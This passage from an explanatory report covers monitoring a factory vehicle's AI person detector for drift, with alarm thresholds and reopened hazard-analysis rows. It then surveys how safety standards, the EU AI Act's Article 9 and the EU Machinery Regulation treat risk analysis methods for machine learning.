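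In the original trials, 2 detections in 1,000 were late, so a normal week has about two. The team sets the threshold at six. If encounters are independent, the chance of reaching the threshold in any one week is:

| Average number of late detections a week | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 1.7% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 6 | 55% |

This threshold causes about one false alarm a year. It catches a threefold rise within two weeks about 80% of the time, but a doubling could easily go unnoticed for a month. The team therefore adds a second threshold of 40 late detections in 13 weeks. The normal total is 26, and random variation would raise it to 40 less than 1% of the time. If the rate doubled for the whole period, the total would reach 40 about 96% of the time.

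When the count reaches either threshold, the motor controller caps the speed at 0.5 metres per second wherever people walk, even if nobody knows the cause yet. The team should decide in advance what evidence it needs to lift the cap, because a slow vehicle delays production and managers will want it back at full speed. Waymo's freeway incidents resumed after it lifted its own restriction.

Suppose the count reaches nine in the second week of November, and the recordings show that all nine workers were wearing the new navy jackets. The team then reopens these rows in Chambers's worksheets:

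| Row | Existing entry | Question |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP, bias amplification | The vehicle detects some objects, such as dark ones, less well | Do the training images include navy jackets? |
| HAZOP, drift | The worst consequence is "potential minor collisions" | Is this still right if the late detections involve people? |
| FMECA, vision system misinterprets its surroundings | Occurrence 5, RPN 315 | Should occurrence be 6, which would make the RPN 378? |
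| LOPA, navigation error caused by drift | The anomaly detector fails one time in ten | Did it flag any of the nine encounters? |

If the anomaly detector really failed one time in ten and its failures were independent, it would have a one-in-a-billion chance of missing all nine encounters. If it did miss all nine, it probably has the same weakness as the main AI, and the team can no longer count it as a separate safeguard against this kind of drift.

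The team can then add reflective strips to the jackets or retrain the model. If the strips work, the old test results remain useful, although the team still has to test the vehicle with the altered jackets. Retraining would mean repeating the tests and measuring the normal rate of late detections again.

The loop covers only people with tags, so the count would not change if visiting contractors, who have no tags, began to wear dark clothing. A yearly review is therefore still useful, provided the team looks for changes that none of its measures would detect.

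### What safety standards leave open

A manufacturer might expect a standard to specify which method to use. Schmitt and colleagues reviewed four documents before proposing ML FMEA, their method for analysing model development:

| Document | Field | What it contains on machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | A duty to look for functional insufficiencies in the specification and data, and a description of the need to analyse training |
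| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles | Duties to use acceptable data, follow best practice and show that the function can cope with variations in the data |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | A duty to analyse whether developers worked rigorously at each stage |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety in any industry | A list of methods that includes FMEA "at the process level", with little guidance |

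Schmitt and colleagues complain that these documents "fail to prescribe specific techniques and methodologies" for the whole of model development. The complaint is largely fair, although they were proposing a technique of their own. TR 5469 names process FMEA, and an annex to ISO 21448 includes a worked example of STPA, but neither document makes its method compulsory. Schmitt and colleagues also describe ISO/PAS 8800 as emerging, but ISO had already published it in December 2024.

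The side-by-side studies don't establish which method is best, so a standards committee that made one compulsory would be guessing. It could still require teams to explain why their chosen method suits the function.

The next international standard may be more specific. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which is the full title of TR 5469, describes available methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, part 1 contains requirements on processes, methods, techniques and architectures. It covers three situations:

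| Use of AI | Example for the factory vehicle |
|---|---|
| AI carries out a safety function | The detector makes the vehicle brake for people |
| A conventional safety function protects people from an AI system | A laser scanner cuts the power when something is too close |
| Engineers use AI to develop a safety function | A language model writes part of the scanner's software |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026.

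The German car industry's VDA guide offers car makers more practical help by matching 15 methods to the phases from concept to maintenance. It warns that the current form of FMEA has limitations for software risks. It also calls for findings from later phases to feed back into earlier ones, so a fault that appears in use should reopen the concept analysis.

The guide is not binding, and it doesn't remove the main difficulty with AI. It covers AI models as software, but says the procedure and prerequisites are the same as for hardware. One prerequisite is a description of what the software should do, so the problem of defining a person remains for the detector.

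In medicine, the main risk management standard is ISO 14971. BS/AAMI 34971 is a guide to applying it to machine learning, and covers hazards such as biased data without replacing the standard's general process. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also points to IEC 31010, an international guide to choosing among risk assessment techniques, and observes that most AI-specific risk standards were written for systems with narrow tasks. This matters little for a vehicle that fetches and delivers, but would matter if the manufacturer added a general-purpose language model that took spoken instructions from staff.

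The demand for clearer methods extends beyond car makers. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, a paper from Germany's occupational safety institute, BAuA, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) call for systematic approaches for machinery.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, with regular reviews and updates. A single analysis before launch would therefore not be enough. The article doesn't specify which method of analysis to use.

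The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty, partly because the supporting standards were late. The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to AI systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Providers of such products may assess AI risks within their existing risk management, so a medical device maker could extend the FMEA it already uses. The Commission must publish guidelines on this by August 2027.

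Systems already on the market before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Drift in a system's surroundings does not count, because the design stays the same. A diagnostic model could become much less accurate after a hospital bought new scanners, and Article 9 would still not apply.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only the quality management standard. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the risk management standard, prEN 18228, as still in development. The German public enquiry on the draft ran until 11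 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), describes risk management as a continuous process. It has sections on testing in real conditions and on collecting and reviewing information after a product goes on sale, where the count of late detections would fit. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft sets no acceptable levels. No section or annex is named after HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees or STPA, and the introduction notes that other standards or regulations can require specific methods. A team would still have to choose a method and justify its own threshold.

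### The Machinery Regulation and self-evolving behaviour

The factory vehicle is a machine, and the European Union has moved machinery out of the direct scope of Article 9. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the harmonised standards for the AI Act, so prEN 18228 could still matter for the vehicle once the standard is finished and officially recognised.

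*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains that the aim is to spare manufacturers two separate assessments. Its example of AI that affects a machine's safety is a vision system that detects humans. EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, about 18 months before the deadline for the new AI requirements. Within the UK, it applies in Northern Ireland, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. A manufacturer in Great Britain would have to meet it to sell the vehicle in Northern Ireland or the EU.

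The regulation already requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could arise as this behaviour evolves in the intended way, if the manufacturer can foresee them when the machine goes on sale.

These rules apply less clearly to a model that stays fixed between updates. The factory vehicle's detector does not learn while the vehicle is driving, so a manufacturer could argue it is not self-evolving. But a manufacturer that sells the vehicle with a retraining service already knows the detector will change. It could include the first few updates in its original risk assessment, along with the tests each new version must pass and the speed cap that applies until it does.
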